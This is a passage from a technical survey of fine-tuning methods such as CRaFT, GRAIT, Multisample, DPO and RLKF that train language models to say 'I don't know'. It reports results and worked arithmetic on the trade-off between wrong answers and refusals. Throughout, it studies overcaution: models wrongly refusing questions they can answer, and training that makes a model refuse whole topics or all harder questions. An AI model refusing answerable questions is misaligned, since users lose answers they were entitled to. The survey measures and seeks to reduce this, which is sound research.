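| Llama-3-8B, TriviaQA | 3.7 | 4.8 | 1.3 | 0.93 |
| Llama-3-8B, Natural Questions | 5.1 | 16.0 | 3.1 | 1.5 |

The step was worthwhile for Llama-2-7B but not for Llama-3-8B, because going back to the untuned model takes less work. When prompted to say "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer, the untuned Llama-3-8B got 31.1% of Natural Questions right and 38.6% wrong, both better than the certainty-only version.

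### Labels without reference answers

Correctness labels require reference answers, which are expensive to collect in specialist fields. Agreement among the replies can stand in for them, on the assumption that a model that keeps giving the same answer probably knows it. Tjandra, Razzak and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models to Appropriately Abstain with Semantic Entropy*, relabeled training data this way. They sampled ten replies per question and had a second language model group them by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer. If s is the share of replies in a group, then

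semantic entropy = −Σ s ln s, summed over the groups.

The value is 0 when all ten replies agree and 2.3 when all ten differ. The training target was "I don't know the answer" for questions above a chosen cutoff and the model's own usual answer for the others.

If six of ten replies to a question are correct, the entropy is 1.23 when the four wrong replies all differ and 0.67 when they are identical. A cutoff of 1 would label the question unknown in the first case and known in the second, although the model is equally accurate in both.

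Tjandra and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct on four datasets and scored it by its distance from a perfect model, where lower is better. With short answers, the model scored 0.428 when tuned on semantic entropy labels, 0.469 when tuned on correctness labels and 0.467 when untuned. With sentence-length answers, the corresponding scores were 0.364, 0.399 and 0.380. The advantage of semantic entropy labels depended on which model grouped the answers. When a smaller model replaced Llama-3-70B, the score for sentence-length answers worsened to 0.411.

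The paper also reports that hallucination rates fell by up to 30.1%, but this figure measures the drop in the distance score relative to a cruder entropy method. Because the score combines wrong answers with missing ones, it can't be used to work out how many additional wrong answers come with each recovered answer.

*KA2L* (2026) also derives known and unknown labels from semantic entropy, but sets the cutoff automatically by trying a range of values and comparing the resulting labels with the original entropy values. This avoids a manual search, but the cutoff then depends on the spread of entropy in the dataset, when it should depend on how many wrong answers a user will accept.

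Estimating certainty from the token probabilities in a single reply would take less compute than sampling several replies, but it can fail completely in small models. *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) reports that such models often give every token a probability above 0.999 even when the answer is wrong. In one example, a model chose option D with apparent certainty, but five samples gave D, A, B, D and C, and the correct answer was B. A probability that high would almost never produce such varied answers, so the samples were presumably drawn with more randomness than the single answer.

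### How labels go wrong

The grader is the most obvious source of error. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) compared three ways of grading with one person's judgments. Exact matching agreed with the person on 63.2% of replies to general questions and 71.2% of replies to medical ones. ROUGE, which measures word overlap, agreed on 82.4% and 83.8%, and a language model acting as judge agreed on 93.4% and 93.8%.

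These differences greatly change the labels. The study sampled five replies per question from Llama-3.2-3B and labeled a question unknown if none was correct. On SciQ, a set of science questions, exact matching labeled 40.0% of the questions unknown, while the language model judge labeled 14.4% unknown. After training on the exact-matching labels, the model attached an "I don't know" marker to 19.0% of its correct SciQ answers, compared with 3.7% after training on the judge's labels.

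Better grading recovered these answers but also led to more wrong ones. The study counts an answer with the marker as correct if its content is right. If marked answers count as refusals instead, then based on the study's figures, switching to the language model judge raised accuracy on SciQ from about 50% to 60% and the hallucination rate from about 19% to 29%. That is about 1 additional wrong answer per recovered answer on SciQ, compared with 2.7 on the medical questions and 3.5 on the general ones. The grader also affected how much weight each question had in training, so the labels may not explain the whole difference.

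The effect of grading errors depends on the cutoff. Cheng and colleagues checked whether the reply contained the reference answer, a method that earlier research had found to agree with people about 90% of the time on TriviaQA. If a grader rejects 5% of correct replies at random, a question that the model always gets right will fail the ten-out-of-ten rule 40% of the time. Under the one-in-256 rule, a grader that accepts one wrong reply in a thousand at random will label 23% of the questions that the model never gets right as answerable. Real errors tend to cluster, which makes both figures smaller. For example, if a spelling is missing from the reference list, the grader may reject every reply that uses it.

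Graders can also mistake an answer for a refusal. In *The Alignment Veto* (2025), a study of cultural knowledge, human annotators reviewed 500 replies that an automatic check had classified as refusals and found that 136 contained a substantive answer. The errors were concentrated in models that wrote long, hedged replies, so the check could overstate how often these models refuse compared with terse ones.

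Lucky guesses cause the opposite error, making unknown questions look known. If a question offers two candidates, as in "Which is larger, A or B?", at least one of 256 guesses will almost certainly be right, so Wei and colleagues' rule will hardly ever produce a refusal example of this type. Consistent with this, the model tuned on those labels got 43.7% of such comparison questions wrong and refused only 5.8%, compared with 18.5% across the whole benchmark. A stricter cutoff helps only if the guesses vary. A model that answers "yes" to every yes-or-no question it doesn't know will be right in every sample whenever the correct answer is yes.

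Models also repeat wrong answers. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun et al., 2025) examined errors that stayed the same across 15 samples. In models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, errors that varied between samples became much rarer as size increased, but consistent errors stayed about as common or became slightly more common. Semantic entropy could not distinguish consistent errors from correct answers. It scored between 0.36 and 0.54 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.82 to 0.92 for errors that varied.

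When a model consistently gives the same wrong answer to a question, labels based on reference answers correctly mark the question as unknown, since none of the replies is right. The recipe of Tjandra and colleagues would count it as known and train the model to repeat its mistake. CRaFT has a milder form of this problem. It takes its refusal examples from the questions with the lowest certainty, so it selects questions with consistent errors last, and the model gets little training in refusing them.

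A second model can reduce the need for reference answers, but not remove it. Tan and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made consistent errors. They combined two small classifiers, one trained on the first model's internal activations and the other on a second model's activations as it read the first model's answers. For Llama-3.1-8B on SciQ, this raised the detection score for consistent errors from 0.79 to 0.87. The classifiers still needed graded answers for training.

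## Mixing and weighting answerable examples in refusal data

Once every question has a label, developers still have to choose the ratio of answers to refusals in the training data, which examples to keep, and how heavily to weight each one. These choices can change how often a model refuses even when the labels stay the same.

### How the ratio moves the threshold

Suppose that half of the questions a model will be asked are known, but its training data contains four refusals for every answer, as in the CRaFT experiments. Suppose also that a question has features three times as common among known questions as among unknown ones. Such a question has a 75% chance of being known in use but only a 3 in 7 chance in the training data, so a model that fits this data well will refuse it. By the same arithmetic, the model will refuse every question with less than an 80% chance of being known in use.

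A model gives the same reply to clear cases whatever the share of refusals in its training data. If its refusal rate on a fixed test rises and falls with that share, it probably cannot tell whether many of the test questions are answerable.

The refusal rate depends on more than the ratio of refusals to answers. In *GRAIT*, Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) repeated the plain-label baseline from the CRaFT experiments, again with 10,000 TriviaQA questions and four refusals per answer, but trained with LoRA. This method trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. Llama-3-8B refused 15.1% of the test questions, down from 41.4% in the CRaFT experiments, and Llama-2-7B refused 11.9%, down from 40.4%, probably because the training was lighter. The switch to LoRA added 1.3 wrong answers for each correct answer recovered with Llama-3-8B and 1.6 with Llama-2-7B. Going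 back to the untuned model adds 0.93 and 2.2 wrong answers per recovered answer, respectively, so the switch was worthwhile only for Llama-2-7B.

### Adding unanswerable problems to reinforcement learning

A model rewarded only for correct answers gains no reward by refusing. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, tested how many unanswerable problems the training data must include to teach refusal. They trained four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems, and replaced 0%, 1%, 10%, 30% or 50% of the problems with unanswerable versions. OpenAI's o3-mini wrote the unanswerable versions, for example by deleting a condition needed for the solution. Correct answers to answerable problems and refusals of unanswerable ones scored 1, and everything else scored 0.

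A share of unanswerable problems that suits one model can fail on another. With none in its training data, Qwen2.5-7B refused 1% of a human-checked unanswerable test set. With 10%, it refused 73%, and its accuracy on five answerable benchmarks fell by 2.8 points on average. With 50%, it refused about 95% of unanswerable questions across three test sets, but its accuracy on the answerable benchmarks fell from about 55% to 45%. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from about 36% to 25% at 50%. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B needed a larger share of unanswerable problems to learn to refuse. It refused about 15% of unanswerable questions at a 10% share and 90% at a 30% share, and its accuracy dropped noticeably only at 50%.

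Accuracy falls because of the scoring, which matches the simplified Abstain-R1 rewards described earlier but without the penalty for wrongful refusals. If u is the share of unanswerable problems in training and the model cannot tell which ones they are, refusing a problem earns a higher expected score when the model's chance of solving it, assuming it has a solution, is below u/(1 − u). That threshold is 11% when u is 10%, 43% when u is 30% and 100% when u is 50%. Raising u makes the model refuse its hardest problems first and eventually every problem it is unsure about.

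Some of the labels were also wrong. Two of the researchers checked a sample and found that about 13% of o3-mini's changes had failed to produce a proper unanswerable problem. When an altered problem still had an answer, training rewarded the model for wrongly refusing to answer it.

Shi and colleagues report accuracy on answerable problems without separating wrong answers from refusals, so their figures do not show what is given up for each answer recovered from refusal. The models also learned to refuse outside mathematics, and Qwen2.5-7B refused 94% of a set of unanswerable factual questions. But the researchers did not test answerable factual questions, where wrongful refusals would have appeared. Liang and colleagues also varied the parts of their training recipe, as discussed under fixed rewards below.

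### Repeating answers in proportion to accuracy

Labelling a question answerable when the model gets at least one reply in ten right treats a question it gets right half the time the same as one it always gets right. The Multisample method, from *Alignment for Honesty* (Yang, Chern and colleagues, 2023), preserves this difference by turning every sampled reply into a training example. The researchers sampled ten replies to each of 8,000 TriviaQA questions, kept the correct ones and replaced each wrong one with a statement of ignorance. A question answered correctly nine times in ten therefore appears with nine answers and one refusal.

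The over-conservativeness score measures wrongful refusals. It is the percentage of questions that the tuned model refuses among those the untuned model answered correctly. The prudence score is the percentage that the tuned model refuses among questions that neither model answers correctly. The table shows both scores for Llama-2-13B-chat. The second test uses unambiguous questions from Natural Questions.

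| Method | TriviaQA, over-conservativeness | TriviaQA, prudence | Natural Questions, over-conservativeness | Natural Questions, prudence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 12.5 | 33.8 | 5.0 | 19.8 |
| Cutoff of one in ten | 9.9 | 47.7 | 9.8 | 31.0 |
| Same cutoff, with confidence stated in words | 10.7 | 58.9 | 13.6 | 51.1 |
| Multisample | 15.9 | 67.7 | 24.4 | 64.7 |

Multisample produced the most wrongful refusals and the most justified ones. The mix of examples probably explains much of this. A question with five correct replies out of ten contributes five refusals under Multisample and none under the cutoff. If the model learns these proportions and then gives its most likely reply, it should refuse questions it gets right less than about half the time. The comparison is therefore between a threshold near 50% and one of 10%, and a cutoff of five in ten would have made it fairer.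 Stating the confidence in words looks like the better tradeoff on TriviaQA, where prudence rose by 11 points and over-conservativeness by less than one.

Accuracy on TriviaQA was 71.3% with the cutoff and 68.9% with Multisample, but Yang and colleagues count a reply as correct if it contains the right answer, even when it also declines to answer. On 1,000 easy questions that the untuned model had written and could answer, the Multisample model was correct on 96.2% and refused 9.4%, so at least 5.6% of its replies did both. Without separate rates, we can't calculate the number of wrong answers per correct one.

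Leaving unknown facts out of the answer targets also helped on the easy questions. Ordinary fine-tuning, which used reference answers even for facts the model did not know, reduced accuracy on these questions from 100% to 87.7%. With the cutoff of one in ten, accuracy was 95.9%. That version used the model's own correct replies as targets, which may have helped too.

### Answerable questions that look unanswerable

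If nearly every question about space travel in the training data ends in a refusal, a model may learn to refuse the whole subject. Contrast examples are meant to prevent this. They are answerable questions that closely resemble ones the model should refuse. "How long did the first crewed flight to Mars take?" has no answer, and its contrast could be the same question about the Moon.

CoCoNot, a 2024 dataset of requests that a model should decline, also includes contrast examples, which resemble those requests but should be answered. *Refusal Tokens* (Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2024) includes both ill-posed questions and questions that need information beyond the model's knowledge among the queries that developers may want a model to refuse. Contrast examples suit the first kind better than the second.

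Contrast pairs seem to contradict CRaFT, which tries to avoid nearly identical questions with opposite targets. They are safest where the reason for refusing is visible in the text, as in a question about a person who flew to Mars. They do less to teach a model the limits of its own memory, because nothing in a question's wording shows whether a particular model remembers a film's release date but not its sequel's.

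### Restoring answers in a second stage

Another option is to teach the model to refuse first, then train it to stop refusing questions it can answer. *Know the Unknown* (Li, Tang and Yang, 2024) did this for questions that come with a passage of text. Some passages contain the answer, while others look relevant but have the wrong date or subject, so they don't answer the question.

In the first stage, the model only learned to classify passages as "Sufficient" or "Insufficient", using 646 questions that each had one passage of both kinds. In the second stage, it trained on 300 answerable questions with additional instructions, such as a required tense, length or format. GPT-4 wrote the replies and revised them until they met every instruction. This was meant to teach the model to follow all its instructions, including the one to reply "Not Provided" when the passage was insufficient.

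The table shows results on 3,320 questions of each type. Each cell gives the percentage of answerable questions answered correctly, then the percentage of unanswerable questions refused.

| Training | Llama-2-7B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.3 / 58.3 | 85.1 / 63.0 | 86.1 / 74.1 |
| First stage only | 52.4 / 84.4 | 77.5 / 75.8 | 76.1 / 86.2 |
| First stage, then ordinary answerable questions | 77.0 / 20.9 | 87.1 / 52.4 | 91.3 / 20.8 |
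| Both stages | 79.7 / 93.0 | 87.3 / 75.3 | 87.6 / 81.2 |

Training on ordinary answerable questions restored the lost answers but removed most of the refusals in two of the three models. For each recovered answer, it added 2.6 new wrong answers to unanswerable questions for Llama-2-7B, 2.4 for Mistral and 4.3 for Gemma. Returning to the untuned models would have added 0.97, 1.7 and 1.2 respectively. The full second stage added only 0.05 for Mistral and 0.43 for Gemma, while Llama-2-7B recovered its answers and also refused more unanswerable questions.

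When refusals disappear like this, the model may still be able to recognize when a passage is insufficient to answer the question. After training on the ordinary answerable questions, Llama-2-7B refused only 20.9% of unanswerable questions, but it classified 66.7% of passages correctly when asked directly. Asking the model to classify passages separately can therefore show whether it can no longer recognize insufficient passages or still recognizes them but doesn't refuse.

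Li and colleagues argue that the ordinary questions taught the model to ignore the instruction to refuse, because the instruction never applied to any of them. This cannot be the whole explanation, because a model that had skipped the first stage was given the same 300 questions and still refused 58.3% of unanswerable questions, exactly as before. The refusals learned in the first stage seem to have been unusually easy to undo. GPT-4's replies may also explain part of the full method's success.

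In tests on newer models, the full method raised Llama-3.1-8B's score on answerable questions from 82.8% to 86.6% but lowered Gemma-3-12B's from 94.2% to 84.7%.

### Selecting and weighting refusals by their gradients

GRAIT, by several of the researchers behind CRaFT, keeps the ratio fixed and uses gradients to choose the refusals and set their weights. An example's gradient is the direction in which changing the model's parameters would raise the loss on that example fastest. A training step moves the parameters a small distance the opposite way. After a step on example a, the loss on example b changes by approximately

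−η (gradient of a · gradient of b),

where η is the learning rate. If the dot product is positive, training on a also teaches the target reply for b. If it is negative, training on a makes that reply less likely. Zhu and colleagues call η times the dot product the influence of a on b, and use it as follows:

1. Measure correctness as CRaFT does, and label a question known if it reaches 50%.
2. For every question, including the known ones, compute the gradient for the reply "I don't know". Let U be the average gradient over unknown questions and K the average over known questions.
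3. For each unknown question with gradient g, compute g · U. Keep the questions with the highest values, since training on them should best teach the model to refuse other unknown questions.
4. Keep the known questions that the model gets right most reliably, one for every four refusals.
5. For each refusal kept, compute s = g · (U − K). Subtracting K lowers the value for refusals that also push known questions toward refusal.
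6. Multiply the loss on each refusal by exp(s/τ), divided by the average of exp(s/τ) over all the refusals kept. The experiments used τ = 0.05. Answered examples keep a weight of 1.

For an example with two-dimensional gradients, let U = (0.3, 0.3) and K = (0.3, 0.1). Refusal A has the gradient (0.3, 0.5), and refusal B has the gradient (0.6, 0.2).

| Refusal | g · U | g · K | s | exp(s/0.05) | Weight |
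|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 7.39 | 1.54 |
| B | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 2.23 | 0.46 |

A and B teach the model to refuse unknown questions equally well, so step 3 ranks them equally. But B affects known questions more, so it gets less than a third of A's weight. With τ = 1, the weights would be nearly equal, at 1.03 and 0.97.

The weights average 1. The paper's text instead constrains them to sum to 1, which contradicts its formula and pseudocode. With 8,000 refusals, a sum of 1 would almost remove refusals from the training.

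### What GRAIT recovered

The next table gives accuracy and then the hallucination rate, in percent. The middle column uses GRAIT's selected examples with equal weights.

| Model and test | Plain labels | GRAIT without weighting | Full GRAIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, MMLU | 44.5 / 39.6 | 42.8 / 26.5 | 43.5 / 27.1 |
| Llama-2-7B, ARC-c | 55.8 / 38.1 | 54.1 / 26.7 | 55.2 / 26.5 |
| Llama-2-7B, TriviaQA | 52.2 / 35.9 | 41.9 / 18.1 | 43.6 / 18.4 |
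| Llama-2-7B, Natural Questions | 22.6 / 60.9 | 20.1 / 48.3 | 20.8 / 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, MMLU | 63.9 / 21.6 | 49.6 / 7.0 | 50.4 / 6.9 |
| Llama-3-8B, ARC-c | 79.4 / 16.2 | 69.1 / 8.6 | 70.2 / 8.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, TriviaQA | 56.6 / 28.3 | 54.3 / 18.3 | 55.3 / 18.3 |
| Llama-3-8B, Natural Questions | 25.1 / 74.9 | 21.6 / 39.1 | 21.9 / 38.8 |

In all eight comparisons, full GRAIT had lower accuracy than plain labels, by 0.6 to 13.5 points, but also fewer wrong answers. Like CRaFT, it mostly improves the choice of what to refuse. Some of these trade-offs are very good, such as on MMLU, where Llama-2-7B lost 1.0 point of accuracy and its wrong-answer rate fell by 12.5 points.

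The last row needs caution because, according to the published figures, the plain-label model never refused a question from Natural Questions, while a model tuned with no refusals left 30.5% unanswered. When prompted to admit ignorance, the untuned Llama-3-8B gave far more correct answers on this test than full GRAIT and about as many wrong ones.

The weighting, the part meant to reduce wrongful refusals, raised accuracy in every row, by 0.3 to 1.7 points. On average it added 0.9 points of correct answers and 0.2 points of wrong ones, or about 0.24 wrong answers per recovered answer. That ratio is low, but the gains are tiny, since 0.8 points on the 1,540 MMLU questions is about 12 answers. When Zhu and colleagues instead added the weights to plainly selected data, accuracy rose by only 0.35 points on average and the hallucination rate rose by 0.46, or 1.3 additional wrong answers per additional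 correct one.

The small effect has two likely causes. First, because the weights average 1, they redistribute emphasis among the refusals without reducing their total share. Second, refusals that strongly affect unknown questions usually affect known ones too. The correlation between the two effects was 0.886, so few refusals taught the model to decline only the questions it couldn't answer.

The choice of answered examples mattered much more. On Llama-3-8B, the researchers replaced the most reliably answered questions in step 4 with either randomly selected known questions or the known questions the model got right least often.

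| Answered examples | MMLU | ARC-c |
|---|---|---|
| Most reliable | 50.4 / 6.9 | 70.2 / 8.7 |
| Random | 61.4 / 20.5 | 78.7 / 15.6 |
| Least reliable | 64.0 / 25.3 | 79.7 / 19.0 |

Random selection recovered 11.0 points of accuracy on MMLU and 8.5 on ARC-c. It added 1.2 and 0.8 wrong answers, respectively, for each correct answer recovered. Going back to the untuned model would have added 1.6 and 1.0, so the change was worthwhile on both tests. A model trained on answers only to questions that are easy for it probably learns to refuse all harder ones.

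With random answered examples, GRAIT's results are also close to those of plain labels, which suggests that most of its caution on these tests came from step 4 and little from the gradients. Zhu and colleagues left the effect of answered examples on refusing out of their theory because they found that the average gradients for answers and refusals were nearly perpendicular. But changing only the answered examples lowered the refusal rate on MMLU from 42.7% to 10.7%.

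### Changing the weight or changing the reply

Other evidence suggests that weighting is a weak tool. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, estimated how strongly each fine-tuning example influenced four models' refusals of unanswerable questions. Unlike GRAIT's dot product, their estimate also accounts for the curvature of the loss. They then selected the top or bottom 2.5% of examples by estimated influence and retrained the models after doubling those examples' weight, deleting them or rewriting their replies.

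Doubling or deleting the selected examples had weak, inconsistent effects, sometimes opposite to the prediction, and other weights did not help. Rewriting the replies as refusals consistently made the models refuse more, and rewriting them as answers made them refuse less. Both effects were larger when the rewritten examples were the selected ones rather than random ones. Rewriting random examples also spread refusals more widely to question types the researchers had not targeted.

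Unlike GRAIT, which reweights every refusal, Luo and colleagues changed a small part of general fine-tuning data, and they mainly measured refusals of unanswerable questions. Their results still suggest that if a refusal example contains a question the model knows, restoring its answer will do more than reducing its weight. The model must be able to recall that answer, because otherwise the rewritten example trains it to guess.

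## Preference pairs that rank a correct answer above a refusal

A preference pair puts a correct answer beside "I don't know" and labels the refusal as the worse reply. Supervised tuning never marks refusal as a mistake when the model knows the answer, however carefully developers choose and weight the examples.

### Building the pairs

Cheng and colleagues used this recipe on Llama-2-7B-chat with questions from TriviaQA:

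1. Label each training question as known or unknown, here with the strict cutoff of ten correct replies out of ten.
2. Fine-tune the model on half of the labeled data, with "I don't know" as the target for unknown questions. This warm-up teaches the model a standard refusal.
3. Put the other half of the questions to the warmed-up model and sample several replies to each.
4. For a known question, pair one of the model's correct replies (better) with "I don't know" (worse).
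5. For an unknown question, pair "I don't know" (better) with one of the model's wrong replies (worse).
6. Train the warmed-up model on these pairs with DPO, in a single pass through the data.

With this cutoff, a question that the model gets right nine times in ten goes to step 5. That step pairs a refusal with the one wrong reply and does not use the nine correct replies.

### How one pair changes the model

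For a single pair, the DPO loss is

loss = −ln σ(β [ln(π(better)/π₀(better)) − ln(π(worse)/π₀(worse))]).

Here π is the probability that the model being trained gives to a whole reply, π₀ is the probability that a frozen copy of the warmed-up model gives to the same reply, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). A smaller β lets the model move further from the frozen copy. Cheng and colleagues set β to 0.1.

Suppose the frozen copy gives the correct answer a probability of 0.3 and the refusal 0.6. Before training, both ratios are 1, and the loss is −ln 0.5 = 0.693. If training reverses the two probabilities, then:

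- for the answer, ln(0.6/0.3) = 0.693
- for the refusal, ln(0.3/0.6) = −0.693
- the difference is 1.386, and multiplying by β gives 0.139
- σ(0.139) = 0.535, so the loss is −ln 0.535 = 0.626.

The model is now more likely to answer than to refuse, but the training loss has fallen by only a tenth, so the loss is a poor guide to whether the model has stopped refusing questions it can answer.

### Why the recipe needs a supervised term

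The loss depends only on how the two probabilities change relative to each other. It would also be 0.626 if the answer fell from 0.3 to 0.15 and the refusal from 0.6 to 0.075. Their combined probability would then fall from 0.9 to 0.225, and the other 0.675 would move to replies outside the pair.

On unknown questions, the better reply is the refusal, so its wording can degrade in the same way. Cheng and colleagues found that a model trained with DPO alone sometimes failed to reproduce the standard refusal accurately. They added the ordinary supervised loss on the better reply with a weight of 0.01, which raised the truthful rate (correct answers plus refusals of unknown questions) from 66.14% to 77.89%. Weights from 0.1 to 1 gave rates between 75.6% and 76.7%.

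With a cutoff of five correct replies in ten, the model produced the refusal properly without the extra term, and adding the term lowered the truthful rate from 74.28% to 72.39%. The grader recognized refusals by their fixed wording, so it would have counted a garbled refusal as a wrong answer. Some of the gain at the strict cutoff may therefore reflect better wording rather than better decisions about when to refuse.

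### How the methods compared on Llama-2

Cheng and colleagues tested three alternatives to DPO. In best-of-10, the warmed-up model writes ten replies, and a separate reward model trained on the preference pairs picks one. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older reinforcement learning method, trains the model to write replies that the reward model scores highly. Hindsight relabeling trains a single model on the labels from all ten cutoffs and uses no preference pairs.

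These are 2024 results on a small model from 2023. Each cell shows the percentage of all questions that the model answered correctly, then the percentage that it didn't know and refused to answer.

| Method | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 37.4 / 29.6 | 19.8 / 41.7 |
| Supervised tuning | 28.6 / 46.2 | 15.9 / 54.0 |
| DPO | 39.3 / 38.6 | 20.9 / 45.6 |
| Best-of-10 | 38.4 / 40.6 | 20.6 / 47.4 |
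| PPO | 35.9 / 40.6 | 23.1 / 42.1 |
| Hindsight relabeling | 27.4 / 48.6 | 15.4 / 56.9 |

On the remaining questions, the model either wrongly refused or gave a wrong answer. These failures made up 25.2% of the TriviaQA test after supervised tuning (19.2% wrongful refusals and 6.0% wrong answers), 22.1% after DPO, 21.0% with best-of-10, 23.5% after PPO and 24.1% after hindsight relabeling.

The table limits how many wrong answers DPO can have added, although it doesn't separate the two failures. Compared with supervised tuning, DPO gained 10.7 points of correct answers on TriviaQA and lost 7.6 points of justified refusals. Each lost refusal can become at most one wrong answer, and a model should rarely make mistakes on questions it got right ten times out of ten. DPO therefore added at most about 0.71 wrong answers for each correct answer it gained. If the model got about a third of the newly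 attempted unknown questions right, as the supervised model did when it attempted unknown questions, the ratio was nearer 0.5.

On Natural Questions, the same calculation gives a maximum of 1.7. In the CRaFT experiments, the corresponding figures for going back to the untuned Llama-2-7B were 2.2 on TriviaQA and 3.3 on Natural Questions, so DPO looks worthwhile on both. Best-of-10 has lower maximums, 0.57 and 1.4, but it has to generate and score ten replies to every question. The supervised model trained on all the data, while DPO started from a model tuned on half of it, which may explain some of the difference between them.

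DPO may also recover answers that are lost because of how models choose tokens. Suppose a model knows 55% of the questions in a group but cannot tell which ones. Supervised tuning then teaches it to answer with probability 0.55 and refuse with probability 0.45. The refusal always begins the same way, but an answer can begin in several ways. If three openings share the 0.55 equally, each has a probability of about 0.18, which is less than the refusal's 0.45, so a model that always takes the most probable next token will refuse.

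If DPO trained to its optimum on such a group, it would multiply the odds of answering by (0.55/0.45)^(1/β). With β = 0.1, the odds would rise from 1.2 to about 9. Each opening would then have a probability of 0.3 and the refusal 0.1, so the model would answer. In a group where fewer than half of the questions are known, training would instead make the refusal more likely. A single pass through the data probably stops well short of the optimum, but it should move the model in the same direction.

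### RLKF and partly known questions

The two kinds of pair in this recipe never compare a correct answer with a wrong one. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Rejection Improves Reliability*, added this comparison in a method called reinforcement learning from knowledge feedback, or RLKF. The pair for each question depends on how many of the model's sampled replies are correct:

| Correct replies | Better reply | Worse reply |
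|---|---|---|
| All | Correct answer | Refusal |
| Some | Correct answer | Wrong answer |
| None | Refusal | Wrong answer |

They trained a reward model on general helpfulness pairs and then on these pairs, and used it to train Llama-2-7B-chat with PPO. Where they had no reference answers, they ranked answering above refusing if more than half of the samples agreed, and refusing above answering otherwise. That rule will reward a model for errors it makes consistently.

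A question that the model gets right half the time never produces a pair containing a refusal. Whether the model should refuse such a question depends on how the reward model generalizes from easier and harder questions, so RLKF has no explicit threshold for answering.

On TriviaQA, Llama-2 with its cautious default system prompt (standing instructions given before the question) got 42.4% right and 36.3% wrong. Without a system prompt, it got 58.9% right and 38.8% wrong. After RLKF, it got 50.1% right and 18.1% wrong. RLKF recovered nearly half of the correct answers lost with the cautious prompt and halved the number of wrong answers.

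The results on mathematics were less clear. The researchers compared RLKF with a supervised model, fine-tuned on the better replies from their arithmetic pairs. On arithmetic, the supervised model got 52.4% of questions right and 37.8% wrong, compared with 31.9% right and 11.9% wrong for RLKF. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, the supervised model refused about 80% of the questions and got 4.7% right and 15.5% wrong. RLKF got 17.0% right and 40.4% wrong, or 2.0 extra wrong answers for each extra correct one. But RLKF had also trained on GSM8K questions, without their answers, while the supervised model had trained only on arithmetic.

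The reward model was weak on new material. After training on the general and arithmetic pairs, it ranked a refusal above a wrong answer for only 41.6% of the GSM8K problems beyond the model's ability. Adding pairs built from agreement on GSM8K raised this to 64.9%, but on problems within the model's ability, the share of pairs ranked correctly fell from 91.6% to 70.6%. Sampling ten replies and refusing when they disagreed worked better on GSM8K, with 20.1% right and 22.9% wrong, although it needed ten times the computation per question.

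Wei and colleagues later tested RLKF on newer models, without retrieved documents, and averaged the results over four benchmarks. Compared with refusal-aware tuning, RLKF raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 19.9% to 24.9% and its hallucination rate from 33.5% to 34.7%, or only 0.24 extra wrong answers per recovered answer. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy rose from 9.8% to 16.5%, but its hallucination rate rose from 11.3% to 39.1%. That is 4.1 extra wrong answers per recovered answer, slightly worse than the 3.9 from going back to the untuned model.

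### Images and tools

In *Delineating Knowledge Boundaries for Honest Large Vision-Language Models*, Song, Hu and colleagues (2026) applied nearly the same method to LLaVA-1.5, a model that answers questions about images. They used 20,000 training questions about clear pictures of things such as landmarks and rare species, so that failures would reflect missing knowledge rather than errors in visual perception. They counted a question as known if at least seven of the model's ten replies were correct.

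After supervised tuning, they tried DPO without an added supervised term, as well as two variants that need no frozen copy of the model. Contrastive preference optimization (CPO) compares the two replies directly. Odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO) combines the supervised loss with a term that raises the odds of the better reply relative to the worse one.

Each cell gives the percentage of all questions answered correctly, then the percentage that were unknown and refused. Unknown questions made up 40% of the test. In the last two columns, the prompt included an instruction to say "I don't know" when the model didn't know the answer, along with two examples.

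| Training | 7B, question only | 7B, with instruction | 13B, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8 / 1.8 | 45.5 / 12.4 | 49.6 / 19.8 |
| Supervised | 34.4 / 32.7 | 27.6 / 36.8 | 27.5 / 39.8 |
| DPO | 51.9 / 5.5 | 45.3 / 17.8 | 49.7 / 21.4 |
| CPO | 44.4 / 13.9 | 42.8 / 24.5 | 43.7 / 30.3 |
| ORPO | 45.9 / 14.1 | 40.0 / 26.5 | 42.7 / 33.9 |

DPO restored all or nearly all of the lost answers but removed most of the justified refusals when the model saw only the question. About 60% of the training questions were known, and the worse reply in each of their pairs was the same stock refusal. This may have made refusals less likely on every question, and DPO had no supervised term to prevent that.

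ORPO did best on the larger model with the instruction. Compared with supervised tuning, it recovered 15.2 points of correct answers and lost 5.9 points of justified refusals, or 0.39 justified refusals for each correct answer recovered. Going back to the untrained model would have lost 0.90 for each. These ratios don't limit the number of wrong answers as tightly as in the Llama-2 comparison, because the model can get a known question wrong up to three times in ten.

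Song and colleagues conclude that preference training strikes a better balance than supervised tuning. But without the instruction, supervised tuning had the highest total of correct answers and justified refusals for both model sizes. Their stronger evidence comes from ScienceQA, a set of science questions not used in training. With the instruction, ORPO answered 28.1% correctly and supervised tuning 24.0%, while their rates of correct refusal were almost the same (35.7% and 35.5%). DPO transferred less well. It refused 82.8% of a set of questions about blurred or obscured photographs, slightly less often than the untrained model did with the same instruction.

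A needless refusal can also be the worse reply when a model has to use software tools. Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Trap*, studied a seven-billion-parameter model that had learned by reinforcement learning to reason before calling tools. It often invented a tool when it didn't have the one it needed. They trained it with DPO on two kinds of pair:

- If the necessary tool was missing, admitting this was better than inventing the tool and its output.
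- If the tool was available, calling it correctly was better than refusing.

The share of replies with invented or misused tools fell from 90.2% to 55.8% when no tools were available, and from 100% to 71.4% when the model had only an irrelevant tool. But the score on ordinary tool tasks dropped from 0.45 to 0.34, so the preference pairs meant to discourage needless refusals did not fully preserve the model's usefulness.

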